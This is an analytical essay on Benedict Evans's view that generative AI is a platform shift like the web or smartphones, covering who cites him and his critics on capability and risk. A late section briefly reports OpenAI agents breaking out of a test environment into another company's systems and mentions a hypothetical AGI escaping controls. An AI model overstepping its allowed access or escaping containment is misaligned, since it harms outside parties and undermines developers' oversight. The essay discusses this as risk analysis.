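# Benedict Evans as an AI Skeptic: His Influence, His Critics and His Record

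## Benedict Evans and his argument about AI

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst in New York who writes and speaks about how new technologies change companies and markets. Generative AI, the software behind products such as ChatGPT, produces text, images and computer code on request. Evans argues that it is as big a change as the internet or the smartphone, and probably no bigger. He judges it mainly by what people and companies do with it.

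Evans began as an equity analyst at investment banks and then held strategy jobs at the mobile operator Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to Computer History Museum's short biography, *Benedict Evans*. Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026) adds that he worked as an independent analyst of the mobile industry, was a partner and analyst at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2014 to 2020, and has been independent again since. He now writes essays, a weekly newsletter that goes to close to 200,000 people, and long slide presentations, or decks, on where the technology industry is heading. The decks listed on his website's *Presentations* page go back to *Mobile is Eating the World* in 2013, and every deck since 2023 has had AI in its title. He went from one deck a year to two in 2025 because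 things were changing so fast, according to *AI Eats the World* (2025), a notice of the deck by the conference organiser Business of Software.

### The platform-shift model

Evans bases his argument on a pattern he sees in the history of computing. Every 10 to 15 years, he says, the industry starts building around a new technology, a change he calls a platform shift. Mainframes gave way to PCs, then came the web, smartphones, and now generative AI. Wilson (2026), who heard Evans speak at the NashTech Connect event, reports that he opened his talk with this idea.

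In the November edition of *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) says that in such a shift, investment, invention and the founding of new companies all move to the new technology. This creates new gatekeepers inside the industry, firms that everybody else has to go through to reach customers, and the profits go to different companies. The new markets also tend to be bigger than the old ones, and the leaders of the previous era lose their central place.

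Companies outside the technology industry have to work out whether a new technology is a tool to buy, a new source of revenue or a threat to their existence, and the answer varies enormously. Evans (2026), in *AI eats the world*, points out that the cost of physical distribution (pressing CDs, printing papers, running stores) had protected music, journalism, television and retail, and that the internet removed that protection. He also compares New York's taxis, which had to contend with Uber, with American hotels, which had to contend with Airbnb, to show that software transforms some industries and changes others only slightly.

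Microsoft is Evans's main example of a leader losing its place. He charts the share of all computers sold worldwide, including smartphones, that ran a Microsoft operating system. Microsoft dominated the PC era, but its share fell once smartphones running Apple and Google software began selling in far greater numbers than PCs ever had. Its share could fall even if it kept its PC customers, because the total number of computers sold grew. Evans says the company became "irrelevant". That is too strong if he means financially, since the same deck lists Microsoft among the four biggest spenders on AI data centers. The word fits better if it means that other people went elsewhere to build new products.

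The model is better at predicting that leadership will change than who will lead, as Evans himself stresses. The first company to enter the market did not win in PCs, browsers, search, social networks or smartphones. His presentations list things that once looked like the future of the internet (AOL, portals, Flash) or of the mobile internet (Nokia, the WAP standard for stripped-down web pages). He puts today's candidates, such as AI browsers and wearable devices, in the same row with question marks after them. The evidence for the pattern is also limited to four earlier platforms and the three changes between them, since generative AI is the case in dispute.

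### Why adoption is the test

If a platform matters because everybody ends up building on it and working with it, its size shows in what people do, so Evans devotes many slides to surveys of use. He calls benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, "problematic, gamed, saturated". He also finds the word AI unhelpful. Evans (2025), in the May edition of *AI eats the world*, argues that people apply the term to whatever has only just started to work. People once saw databases as a superhuman memory and now see them as software. His favourite example is the automatic elevator, which Otis launched in 1950. A button took over the elevator attendant's whole job, and after a while nobody thought of it as automation.

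So he looks at how often people use chatbots. In May 2025 he asked why, if chatbots are life-changing, so many more people use them every week than every day. He left open whether daily use would grow with time or the product was at fault. By 2026 he was blunter, saying of people who open a chatbot a couple of times a week at most that "it hasn't changed their life", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

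Evans explains the gap by comparing AI with the first spreadsheets. *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2024) quotes Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the early spreadsheet program VisiCalc, as saying that the program could do in 15 minutes work that had taken some of its users 20 hours. An accountant would have seen the point at once, but a lawyer watching the same demonstration would have thought it very clever and had no use for it. The software is equally capable in both cases, but its value depends on whether the person watching already has the task it does well.

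Programmers took to generative AI as accountants took to spreadsheets. In 2024 Evans listed coding as an immediate fit because errors are easy to see, and put the efficiency gain at 20 to 30 percent. He also listed marketing, where there is often no single wrong answer, but advised care with customer support. By May 2026 he was showing a chart of company spending on AI by type of work, with coding as the example of product-market fit, which means that a product meets a need so well that customers keep using it and paying for it. The chart also includes legal work, so at least some lawyers have now found a use for AI.

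Evans also applies the comparison to jobs. He charts accountants' share of American employment across the twentieth century as an example of a job that changed rather than disappearing as the elevator attendant's did. He regards change as the more common outcome.

### Tools and the companies that use them

The spreadsheet story explains why one person sees a use for AI and another does not, but it leaves out the organisation they both work for. Evans turns to organisations in his September 2026 essay *AI, tools and transformation*. He challenges an idea popular in Silicon Valley, that companies will need far less packaged software once anybody can ask a model to write a program or do the task itself. He accepts that the idea is attractive, because a big American company runs hundreds, perhaps thousands, of pieces of software and is still full of boring, repetitive work.

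Evans replies that most people do not build tools and do not see their own work as something a tool might change. A really good divorce lawyer thinks all day about clients and cases, not about what great software for legal discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) would do. Somebody who knows what AI can build might walk around the same office and see uses for it everywhere. AI companies now employ "forward-deployed engineers" to do this.

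Evans argues that most of what software has automated in recent decades was not obvious beforehand, even to people who build software. The problem was part of some other task, and half a dozen companies might fail to solve it before one found the right approach. Making code cheaper does little to help, because the hard part is knowing that you need a tool and what it should do. Evans had made the point earlier in his newsletter, in a passage that the design studio Big Medium quoted. He wrote that the users of successful software generally had not seen the problem it solved and could not have worked out what belonged on each screen.

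Then everybody else has to use it. One employee may see a better way to handle the company's bills, but the process can involve 50 or 500 people in five departments, three core record-keeping systems and four sets of regulations. No one can change that process alone from a chat window. The company has to decide on the change and make a purchase, and Evans expects the sales process to take 18 months.

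Evans still expects software to change. He describes work as moving constantly between improvised and institutional methods. The accounting firm PwC hires three or four thousand graduates a year and manages them with dedicated software, while a firm that hires ten uses email and a shared spreadsheet. As a task becomes frequent and involves money and risk, the company needs security, audits and somebody accountable, so a dedicated product replaces the spreadsheet. AI lets the small firm keep its spreadsheet for longer. The chatbot becomes another improvised tool, alongside Excel and email, and it will take some tasks from dedicated software and lose others to it.

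Evans thinks companies have already tried simply handing out AI, by giving all their staff Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, or something like it. A few people use it heavily, a larger group uses it a couple of times a week, and many hardly touch it. He says the result would have been mostly the same if companies had handed out PCs with Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of its day, in 1983, or web browsers in 1997. Giving staff browsers was sensible, but no retailer built an online store that way. Pilots, the small trials that companies run instead, have a different problem. Roughly half of them work, which he considers normal, but a board that has run five or ten wonders how this can ever scale to its hundreds of workflows.

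In the essay, Evans argues from examples. He offers no survey to support his picture of who uses Copilot, and the parallels with 1983 and 1997 illustrate his argument but cannot establish that AI will follow the same course. The first two steps of the argument assume that a person has to notice the need for a tool. A model with access to a company's email and records might identify some of those needs. Evans does not discuss that possibility here, although in his May 2026 deck he imagines an AI that listens to a million customer calls a day and asks what it would notice. The step about 500 people in five departments is stronger, because somebody would still have to approve the change and get everyone to go along with it.

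### From *AI eats the world* to *AI Questions*

Evans published four slide decks titled *AI eats the world* between November 2024 and May 2026, and his emphasis changed considerably over that time. In the first, he asked how far the models would scale, meaning keep improving as developers added data and computing power, how they were useful, and how companies would deploy them. He left open whether scaling would slow down, which would make AI "just" more software, or continue, in which case the models might do everything.

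In May 2025 Evans put a question mark over generative AI on his platform-shift slide and noted that the change could be a lot bigger if the models really did keep scaling. Most of the deck covered other topics. By then he was describing the models as commodities, "for now", and asking why so few people used them daily.

The November 2025 deck has his frankest statement of where the comparison with earlier shifts might fail. He wrote that people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the next year with PCs, the web and smartphones, but nobody knows how much better large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could get. This is a big concession because his method relies on comparisons with the past. He added that being "only" as big as mobile or the internet "seems like enough". He put the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $400 billion for 2025,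 compared with about $220 billion in his deck of a year before.

By May 2026 the figure planned for that year was $700 billion. Evans had dropped the slide about unknown limits, which was odd because nobody had answered the question. In its place he offered what he called a provisional thesis that the AI labs cannot build every application themselves, so models will become infrastructure and the innovation will happen in products built on top of them. He added that these might be the wrong answers, and closed by advising his audience to "presume radical uncertainty". On a podcast that June he summed up the presentation as "80 slides of saying we don't know", according to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you’ll hear this year*.

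On a slide he used in 2024 and again in May 2025, Evans proposed that every question about AI has one of two answers: it will work like every other platform shift, or no one knows. In the more modest 2026 version, he replaced the first answer with a question about what happened the last time everything changed. The earlier version is almost impossible to refute because any outcome would fit one of its two answers, so a fair test of Evans has to use his narrower claims about usage, revenue and competition.

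Evans gave his next deck, in November 2026, a new title, *AI Questions*, and presented it at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki.

### What he doubts

In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, the podcast host Shane Parrish asked Evans for his most controversial opinion on AI, and Evans replied that it was "being a centrist". He thinks AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but also "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". His base case is that the industry will build everything new around AI for 10 or 15 years before something else comes along. He says of AI that in ten years "it'll just be software", and he expects its effects on employment and productivity to resemble those of earlier platform shifts.

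Some people compare AI to electricity or the industrial revolution. Evans is skeptical of that larger claim, and Evans and Torenberg (2025) discussed the disagreement in *AI Eats the World*, a podcast from Evans's former firm. He also doubts that the companies making the models will keep most of the profits, and that anyone can say what artificial general intelligence (software with roughly the general ability of a human mind) would be.

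Evans believes that AI works, and people who cite him as doubting it are mistaken. He calls what has happened to programming a generational change, and says that AI, at minimum, automates a broad class of things that used to need a person. *Avoiding AI Will Not Help You in the Long Run*, a Wealthsimple magazine piece for ordinary savers, takes its headline advice from him. He also thinks the models make mistakes, and in November 2025 he saw no indication that the mistakes would go away. He concluded that people should find work for them in which errors do not matter much or checking is easy.

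Evans sums this up by saying that AI gives you "infinite interns". In the same deck, he used steam power to illustrate what so much extra cheap labour might mean. By his rough figures, steam had given Britain the equivalent of five times its population in workers by 1900. But comparing AI to steam also compares it to the industrial revolution, a comparison he otherwise leaves to people who think AI is much bigger than the iPhone.

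## Who cites Evans, and for what purpose

Most of Evans's readers work in technology, media and finance. He tells potential sponsors that Benedict's Newsletter reaches senior people at Apple, Google, Microsoft, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, as well as some government bodies, and that half of the recipients open it. He counts over 600 founders and chief executives among the recipients, and over 700 other senior managers. These figures are meant to sell sponsorships, and even if they are accurate, these executives make up less than 1 percent of the list.

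How people use Evans's work is better evidence of his influence. They tend to take the part relevant to their own question, and some use it to support claims that go further than his.

### Investors

Investment professionals were sharing Evans's November 2025 deck by the end of that month. In CFA UK's *Benedict Evans's (former a16z partner) Autumn update on AI* (2025), a post to the technology forum of a British society for investment professionals, Todor Kostov linked to the slides and listed their main points with help from Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool that summarises documents. Most of the list is about who will make money from AI. If models become commodities, profits should move to companies with the best product, private data about an industry, or existing access to customers. Kostov also passed on Evans's points that fear of missing out is driving the big cloud companies' spending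 and that OpenAI is paying for its plans through circular deals with partners such as Nvidia and Oracle, but he did not suggest buying or selling anything.

For one item on the list, Kostov repeated an MIT report's figure that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Evans himself thinks roughly half of them work, so an investor who remembered only the 95 percent figure would be much more pessimistic than Evans.

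Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, had Evans on its podcast in December 2025. The firm promised listeners that he would sort out what is real and what is hype. It repeated his point that AI affects industries unevenly and, surprisingly for an AI investor, conceded that most people still struggle to find an everyday use for it. It also promised a discussion of what would have to happen for AI to count as more transformative than the internet. But Evans used to work at the firm, so the invitation is weak evidence of what other investors think of him. The asset manager Coronation, which has no such history with him, has also listed him as a speaker on "AI eats the world".

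In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), Evans questioned whether the company has any lasting advantage over its rivals. Within days, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn summarised the essay at length in *Beneath the surface glamour, OpenAI's "Four Dilemmas"* (2026) and added that investors needed to reassess OpenAI's long-term value. Evans had not offered any investment advice, though an investor could reasonably draw Wallstreetcn's conclusion from his argument.

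### Executives, and why a centrist suits them

Evans names 14 companies for which he has given presentations in the last few years, including Alphabet, Amazon, LVMH, L'Oréal, Axa and Swiss Re. Four are telecoms operators (AT&T, Deutsche Telekom, Verizon and Vodafone), which should recognise one of the arguments in his May 2026 deck from their own history. He compared AI models with mobile networks, a trillion-dollar industry in which other companies built the things people use and kept the value (Evans, 2026).

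Evans also gets material from these audiences. In his February 2026 interview with Stratechery, he mentioned speaking to an insurance company that morning and told a story he had heard after another talk, from a woman who had just retired from a big accounting firm. Her first job, in the 1980s, was to check that all of a multinational's subsidiaries agreed on what they had paid each other. The auditors laid 75 sheets of graph paper along one side of an empty meeting room and 75 along another, then spent three months filling in the floor. Evans pointed out that there are more auditors now than there were then. In the same interview, he traced his idea of the chatbot as one more improvised tool beside Excel to a conversation with somebody at Walmart.

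Evans suits executives partly because he takes AI seriously enough to justify a budget without asking them to take a position on superintelligence. Kostov's summary, for example, includes his four steps by which companies deploy a new technology. They absorb it as a feature of what they already sell, automate the obvious tasks, invent new products, and finally find that somebody has changed the question their business was answering. A board can work out which step it has reached, but it can do very little with a warning that AI may end the human race or an assurance that AI is a fad.

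Conference organisers and podcast hosts advertise Evans as a calm voice on AI. Intercom, which sells AI customer service software, set him against both "utopian promises" and "doomsday scenarios" in *Beyond the AI hype*, its write-up of his talk at its first customer service summit. His 2024 deck had advised care with customer support, so he was an odd choice if Intercom wanted an endorsement, but a calm speaker who thinks AI is important may have been enough. Lenny's Newsletter, whose podcast is for people who build software products, promised that he would explain why "things will probably be okay". It also featured his advice to ask whether AI can do your whole job or only a task within it, rather than what percentage of the job it can do. The writer Ian Leslie, who had him on to discuss the same subject, called him "My Favourite Tech Analyst" in *How To Think About AI and Jobs* and contrasted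 his knowledge of history and economics with the "spurious assertions" that dominate the field.

Boards would want a calm guide whether or not the situation was calm, so a view that is convenient for them can still be wrong.

Some people use Evans's work while rejecting part of it. In *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans' Latest AI Deck* (2026), the designer Andy Budd accepts that model makers could end up like mobile carriers. He uses this to warn founders that a product that only passes requests to somebody else's model is easy to copy, so they need to own something else, such as a workflow, a customer relationship or useful data.

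Budd disagrees with Evans about jobs. Evans argues from history that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others that are hard to see in advance. Budd replies that when earlier machines took over physical work, memory and calculation, people moved up into planning, analysis and judgement, which AI is now starting to do. Budd thinks programmers may be safe for a while because most companies have a long backlog of software to build. Once that is cleared, a company whose engineers can each do the work of three may not want three times as much software forever, and "at some point, the CFO notices". Budd suspects that the number of designers has already peaked. Evans's audit story is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that automating a task must abolish the job, but the growth of one profession can't settle Budd's question about how many people a company will need.

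### Journalists and other writers

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, has interviewed Evans every year since 2024 and says Evans inspired him when he started the newsletter. In February 2026 he asked Evans whether AI had killed the software industry. Evans called it delusional to think that middle managers would build their own tools. Thompson agreed, but used the point for his own theory that software companies might stay useful and profitable while investors lose interest in them, as happened to Microsoft, whose share price hardly moved from about 2001 to 2015.

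Thompson also suggested that AI might remove the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people, allowing far larger companies than exist now. Evans was doubtful. He said Soviet planners could manage railways and tractors, but one office in Moscow could not run a complex modern economy, even with mainframes. He added that people had expected email, and then the workplace messaging service Slack, to fix communication inside companies. He conceded that AI might do better if it could read all of a company's email, calendars and meeting notes.

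Big Medium's *What does AI do to software* similarly cites Evans to argue that AI does not kill software. The studio was most interested in his expectation that AI products will develop in two stages, as phone apps did. The first phone apps put existing services such as the photo site Flickr on a smaller screen. Instagram, Snap and TikTok came later and made things that depended on having a phone.

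Simon Willison, the programmer, has been quoting Evans on his blog since 2019. Willison, in *5 posts tagged “benedict-evans”*, collects five passages, four of them about AI, and all four concern the difference between an impressive model and a useful product:

- In October 2023 he chose a passage on how ChatGPT lets people ask for anything, but makes them memorise obscure phrases as they did before computers had buttons and menus.
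- In July 2024 it was Evans's view that a chatbot looks like a finished product and isn't one.
- The February 2025 quotation compares asking a language model for precise facts with asking an Apple II, an early home computer, to be as reliable as a mainframe. Evans thought this missed the point, because important new technologies often start out bad at the old job and good at something else.
- A year later Willison picked out Evans's complaint that OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit.

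Willison mostly quotes Evans without comment, and the passages he chooses are consistently criticism of products rather than forecasts.

### How questions turn into verdicts

Evans opened his essay on OpenAI by saying that the company seemed to him to have four strategic questions. On 20 February 2026 the technology news site Slashdot summarised the essay under the headline "OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in and No Real Plan ...". Its summary described the questions as problems that no amount of fundraising could cover up, and Wallstreetcn called them dilemmas.

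Some of Slashdot's headline is fair. Evans did write that OpenAI has no unique technology. He also wrote that it has no network effect, but he added "so far" and named developments that could change this, such as models that keep learning from their users. The claim that OpenAI has no real plan is the furthest from the essay. Evans described OpenAI's plan to build every layer of the business, from chips to applications, and called it "nice, neat, coherent". He then explained why he doubted it would give the company the power that Microsoft or Apple had. Two days after Slashdot's story, Evans (2026) was blunter in *Benedict's Newsletter*, where he reduced the essay to a few flat statements and ended by asking "What's the plan?"

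The comparison with Netscape, the early web browser that lost to Microsoft, changed more when others repeated it. Slashdot and Wallstreetcn both attributed it to Evans and stopped at Netscape's defeat. In the essay, Evans says that a lot of people make the comparison, and agrees that chatbots are as hard to tell apart as browsers were. But he adds that Microsoft's victory didn't matter in the end, because other companies created the valuable things on the web. Without that ending, the comparison reads as a prediction that Google will beat ChatGPT, when Evans was suggesting that the winner of the chatbot market might not gain much from winning.

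Others also presented his claim about commodity models without his qualifications. In May 2026 Evans wrote that "so far, models do seem to be commodities", and limited the point to most general and consumer uses. In June the Taiwanese site TechNews ran the headline *模型已商品化，算力不再是萬靈丹* (2026), which means that models have already become commodities and computing power is no longer a cure-all. The description of a March podcast episode, *Benedict Evans: OpenAI’s Moat Problem & the Future of Software*, used the phrase "zero network effects" for foundation models, also without "so far".

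In China, Huxiu's *AI 经济学八条* (2026) presented his views as eight truths about the economics of AI that counter the frenzy. One is that nobody can predict how AI will turn out. Another is that coding is the only use of AI with real product-market fit, which is close to what Evans wrote in February, that software development was the one place where AI was really working.

Evans is easy to quote without his qualifications because he writes short, quotable sentences and puts the qualifications around them. The summary that CFA UK members received, which was written with a machine's help, kept the qualifications better than the headlines did. It said that models "may become commodities" and that nobody knows how far they will improve.

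### Reach and effect

*How will OpenAI compete?* drew hundreds of votes and comments after iamskeole (2026) posted it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter used the essay to discuss whether cheap Chinese models would leave every AI company without protection from rivals. Governments have also heard from Evans, whom the Singapore Conference on AI listed as a contributor in December 2023.

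But nobody in these cases reports changing an investment, a budget or a product because of him. A client list doesn't show whether a company booked him to help it make a decision or to fill an hour at an annual meeting. Executives may also like him because he puts into words what they already thought. Evidence that he influenced decisions might be a fund letter or a chief executive's account of how his argument led to a choice. Thompson's tribute is the clearest evidence that Evans changed what somebody did, but it concerns the founding of a newsletter, years before ChatGPT.

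Readers can also value Evans without being persuaded by him. The sign-up page for *Benedict's Newsletter* carries a recommendation from the author Bruce Sterling, who appreciates Evans's efforts "maybe more so when I believe him less".

### His commercial ties

Evans earns money from people with a stake in AI. He speaks and consults for companies, charges $150 a year for the premium edition of his newsletter, and sells sponsorship. Benedict's Newsletter lists Google, McKinsey and Nasdaq among its past sponsors. The issue of 22 February 2026 opened with an advertisement from Slack, which warned that waiting to adopt AI agents would be costly and promised returns of 33 hours per person per week. In the same issue, Evans still questioned OpenAI's prospects and remarked that if Accenture had to tie promotions to the use of its AI tools, it probably had not given senior staff many useful ones.

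Evans's tie to Google deserves the most scrutiny, because its parent company is on his list of clients and he treats Google's existing access to users as a major advantage over OpenAI in the OpenAI essay. But Amazon is also a client, and in the same essay Evans put it among the companies that had so far failed to produce a competitive frontier model.

His links to venture capital are harder to assess. Former partners of venture firms often keep a share of the profits from funds they worked on, so Evans may still have one at Andreessen Horowitz. When he explained to Stratechery why specialist software is more than a database, he used the example of Everlaw, a legal software company the firm had backed, and disclosed the connection. Mosaic Ventures' *Our People* lists him as a venture partner at the London firm, which he joined after Andreessen Horowitz. The page is undated and he now calls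 himself independent, so he may have given up the role. If he still holds it, it would matter most for his view that the value in AI will go to new products built on the models, since the companies that make them are the ones a venture firm can buy into early.

Evans also has a simpler incentive, because a speaker on AI does best when the subject is important and nobody knows how it will turn out, which is what Evans argues. None of this shows that he is wrong or slants his opinions. One Slashdot reader dismissed the OpenAI essay as coming from an analyst invested in other companies, but gave no evidence of such investments. The usage figures Evans relied on in that essay came from OpenAI.

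## Whether the comparison with earlier platforms underrates capability and danger

Executives can use Evans's work without taking a position on superintelligence, but he has one. In *Ways to think about AGI* (May 2024), he accepted that software equivalent to human intelligence would be a very big deal and that no known law of physics rules it out. He argued that nobody knows whether today's models lead there, and that by default we should expect more software and more automation.

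### Why Evans expects more software

Experts disagree about how close AGI is, and Evans thinks they would all admit that they don't know. They have no theory of what general intelligence is, why large language models work so well or how much better the models can get, so he treats their forecasts as intuition. He doesn't think polling more experts would help, and compares it to surveying theologians about the nature of God, or bundling subprime mortgages and calling the result AAA bonds. He also recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Evans says that forecast should make people hesitate, though he doesn't say it makes today's experts wrong.

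Evans prefers to compare AI with the Apollo program. NASA's engineers had a theory of gravity and understood rockets well enough to calculate what would happen if they made one 25 percent bigger. Given the weight, thrust and fuel, Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether the Saturn rocket would reach the moon. Evans says AI developers can't make that kind of calculation, because they can see their rocket going up but don't know how far away the moon is.

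He also warns against defining AGI into existence. Someone might define it as a new form of life equal to people in every way, then assume that more computing power would make it far cleverer and that it could escape any controls. Such a system would be dangerous, but all the danger comes from the assumptions. Evans compares this with the medieval philosopher Anselm, who tried to prove that God exists by making existence part of the definition of God. A real general intelligence might be faster than a person but no cleverer, or very useful but only about as clever as a dog.

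Earlier waves of AI either became ordinary software or failed. Evans expects this one to bring pain and scandals, as automation always has, and then "life will go on". He calls this the answer he prefers. A few months earlier he had included an exception, telling the marketing magazine Contagious that AI would just be software unless it became AGI and killed everyone.

In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), Evans turned to the narrower question of whether a better model is more useful. He described asking ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT got it wrong, and kept getting it wrong after he gave it the census document and told it where to look. A slightly better model would not have helped, because he would still have had to look up the number to check the answer. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, such errors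 were a fundamental property of the technology.

But Evans also suspected that this was the wrong test, since new technologies often start out bad at the old task. People accepted a phone that breaks when dropped and has a battery that lasts a day instead of a week because they wanted what an iPhone could do. His own forecast depends on the models not generalising entirely. He pointed out that every company building a separate AI product is betting on the same thing, since nobody would need the product if they did.

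### AI that does AI research

AI now does a growing part of the work of making better AI, whereas engineers designed each new PC themselves, even when they used PCs to do it. If AI could do all of that work, each model might build a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reported from Silicon Valley that experts there expect this within a couple of years. Nothing similar happened with the web or the smartphone, so the pattern they followed might be a poor guide to AI's future. Most people who make this objection are not responding to Evans specifically.

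The evidence that AI capability is growing fast is much stronger than it was when he wrote those two essays, especially in mathematics. In November, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

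Programmers have also handed AI agents jobs that used to take teams. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), described translating about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), described a similar project at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two.

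Evans would not dispute the rewrites. He told Stratechery in February 2026 that AI had made any given piece of software ten times, maybe a hundred times, quicker and cheaper to produce. He also has a good explanation for both kinds of result. He wrote in his May 2026 deck that AI can automate anything "where verification is scalable", meaning that somebody can check huge amounts of output with little effort. Lean can check a proof, and engineers can test a rewritten program against the original. The original also defines what the new program should do, and Evans has long considered working that out the hard part of making software. When Ben Thompson asked in the Stratechery interview whether the industry was extrapolating too much from coding, Evans agreed that it was.

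But this explanation also shows how the elevator problem can be solved. Evans could not use ChatGPT's number because he had no easy way to check it. A model that makes mistakes can still produce a result that is certain if something else catches them, as Lean does in mathematics. AI research is also partly checkable, because a developer can change the training method and measure whether the new model does better. Recursive self-improvement would require AI to be good at AI research, not at accounts payable or divorce law, and AI research is closer to coding than most work is.

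In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so it would be only partly fair for Evans to dismiss the forecasts as more averaged intuition. That month METR, which evaluates AI models, also published a report on the acceleration of AI research, which Mowshowitz (2026) ranked among the week's three big stories in *AI #194*. Still, the group's forecasts had recently changed a lot, since even the author who expected such AI soonest had previously given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

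Evidence from the wider economy fits Evans's view much better. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science* (September 2026), surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

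AI research could run into the same problem. Suppose half the time in a project goes on having ideas and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI cut the first half to nothing, the project would take half as long. That would be a big gain, but far short of an explosion. For research to go much faster than that, AI would also have to find ways to learn more from fewer experiments, or the labs would need far more chips.

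Furman's estimate is weaker evidence against the self-improvement argument than it may seem, because it covers the whole American economy up to now, and a lab could automate much of its own research before the effect was visible in national statistics. It is good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, makes a similar point about ordinary use, asking whether anybody who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle Erdős conjectures. Probably nobody does, but people who worry about self-improvement are not worried about everyday uses like this.

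In the May 2026 deck, Evans answers people who call AI totally different by pointing out that mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones all "looked totally different" in their day. This is a fair reply to excitement, and would also be one to a claim that AI is special because the sums of money are so large. It does not answer the claim that AI can do the research that produces its next version, because none of those platforms did that. So the comparison still seems a good guide to how companies will adopt AI, but a weak one to how capable the models will become.

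### Critics who dislike the label

Most critics who discuss Evans by name object on economic grounds. Arun Shekhawat thinks Evans is about right on the scale of the change but wrong to call it a platform shift. His *Market Reorganization, Not 'Platform Shift'* argues that a new platform should have network effects and keep its users locked in, as Apple's iOS and Google's Android did. One person's use of ChatGPT doesn't make it better for the next person, and people switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from week to week. Google, Microsoft and Facebook are adding AI to products that already have network effects and lock-in. On this view, the AI companies are suppliers and the existing platforms are getting stronger.

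Evans agrees with most of this, including the point about network effects. But he uses "platform shift" to mean a move in investment and new companies, which can happen whether or not the model makers have any power over their customers. Shekhawat does weaken the theory's claim that the old leaders lose their central place. In the Contagious interview, Evans admitted that these shifts are "never neat and tidy", and that mobile had turned out to be great for Facebook. If Google and Microsoft come out of this shift stronger, the term will still describe where new companies get started, but it will have been misleading about who loses.

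In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach calls Evans's framing "fascinating but incomplete". He summarises it as the view that we know AI matters but not how, and thinks the evidence already points towards models becoming commodities. He and Shekhawat are both arguing about who will make money. No safety researcher seems to have published a long reply to Evans, so the objection about danger below is one people make to the general view he holds.

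### If nobody knows, "just software" needs an argument too

If nobody knows how far the models are from general intelligence, as Evans says, then nobody can say that they are far from it, and a forecast that AI will be "just software" needs evidence as much as a forecast of AGI does. His evidence is that every earlier wave of AI ended up as just software. This has some weight, but those waves ended because the technology stopped improving, and Evans says nobody knows whether the current technology will stop improving too.

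The phrase also confuses what people call a technology with what it can do. People stopped calling automatic elevators automation once they got used to them, and Evans suggests they may one day come to see a model with general intelligence as just software. But a system that could break into a power company's computers could still do so after people started calling it software.

Evans is right that a definition can't prove danger, and some people who fear AI would accept his comparison with religion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complains about people who discuss AI risk in a quasi-religious way, though he takes the risks seriously and thinks others have analysed them soberly for years. Sober analysis doesn't require a definition of AGI. Analysts can ask whether a particular model can find security holes, whether it stays within the limits its developers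 set, and whether they would notice if it didn't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which is some evidence for at least one of the assumptions Evans objected to. The incident doesn't justify every alarm. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but called the public conversation that September "absurd and irresponsible".

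### How a small risk can decide the matter

Evans concedes that his Apollo comparison has a flaw, because if Apollo had gone wrong, it could not have ended humanity, "even theoretically". He then asks whether people should worry or shrug about a risk that is real but unknown, and doesn't really answer.

One way to judge whether a precaution against an AI disaster is worthwhile is to multiply the cost of the disaster by the reduction in its probability. In a made-up example, a disaster would cost the world $1,000 trillion, and a precaution, such as longer testing before each new model, costs $1 trillion. If the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves $10 trillion on average, ten times what it costs. It is worth buying even though there was a 98 percent chance of no disaster without it. If it only cuts the chance from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent, it saves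 $100 billion on average and is a waste of money. The break-even point is a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

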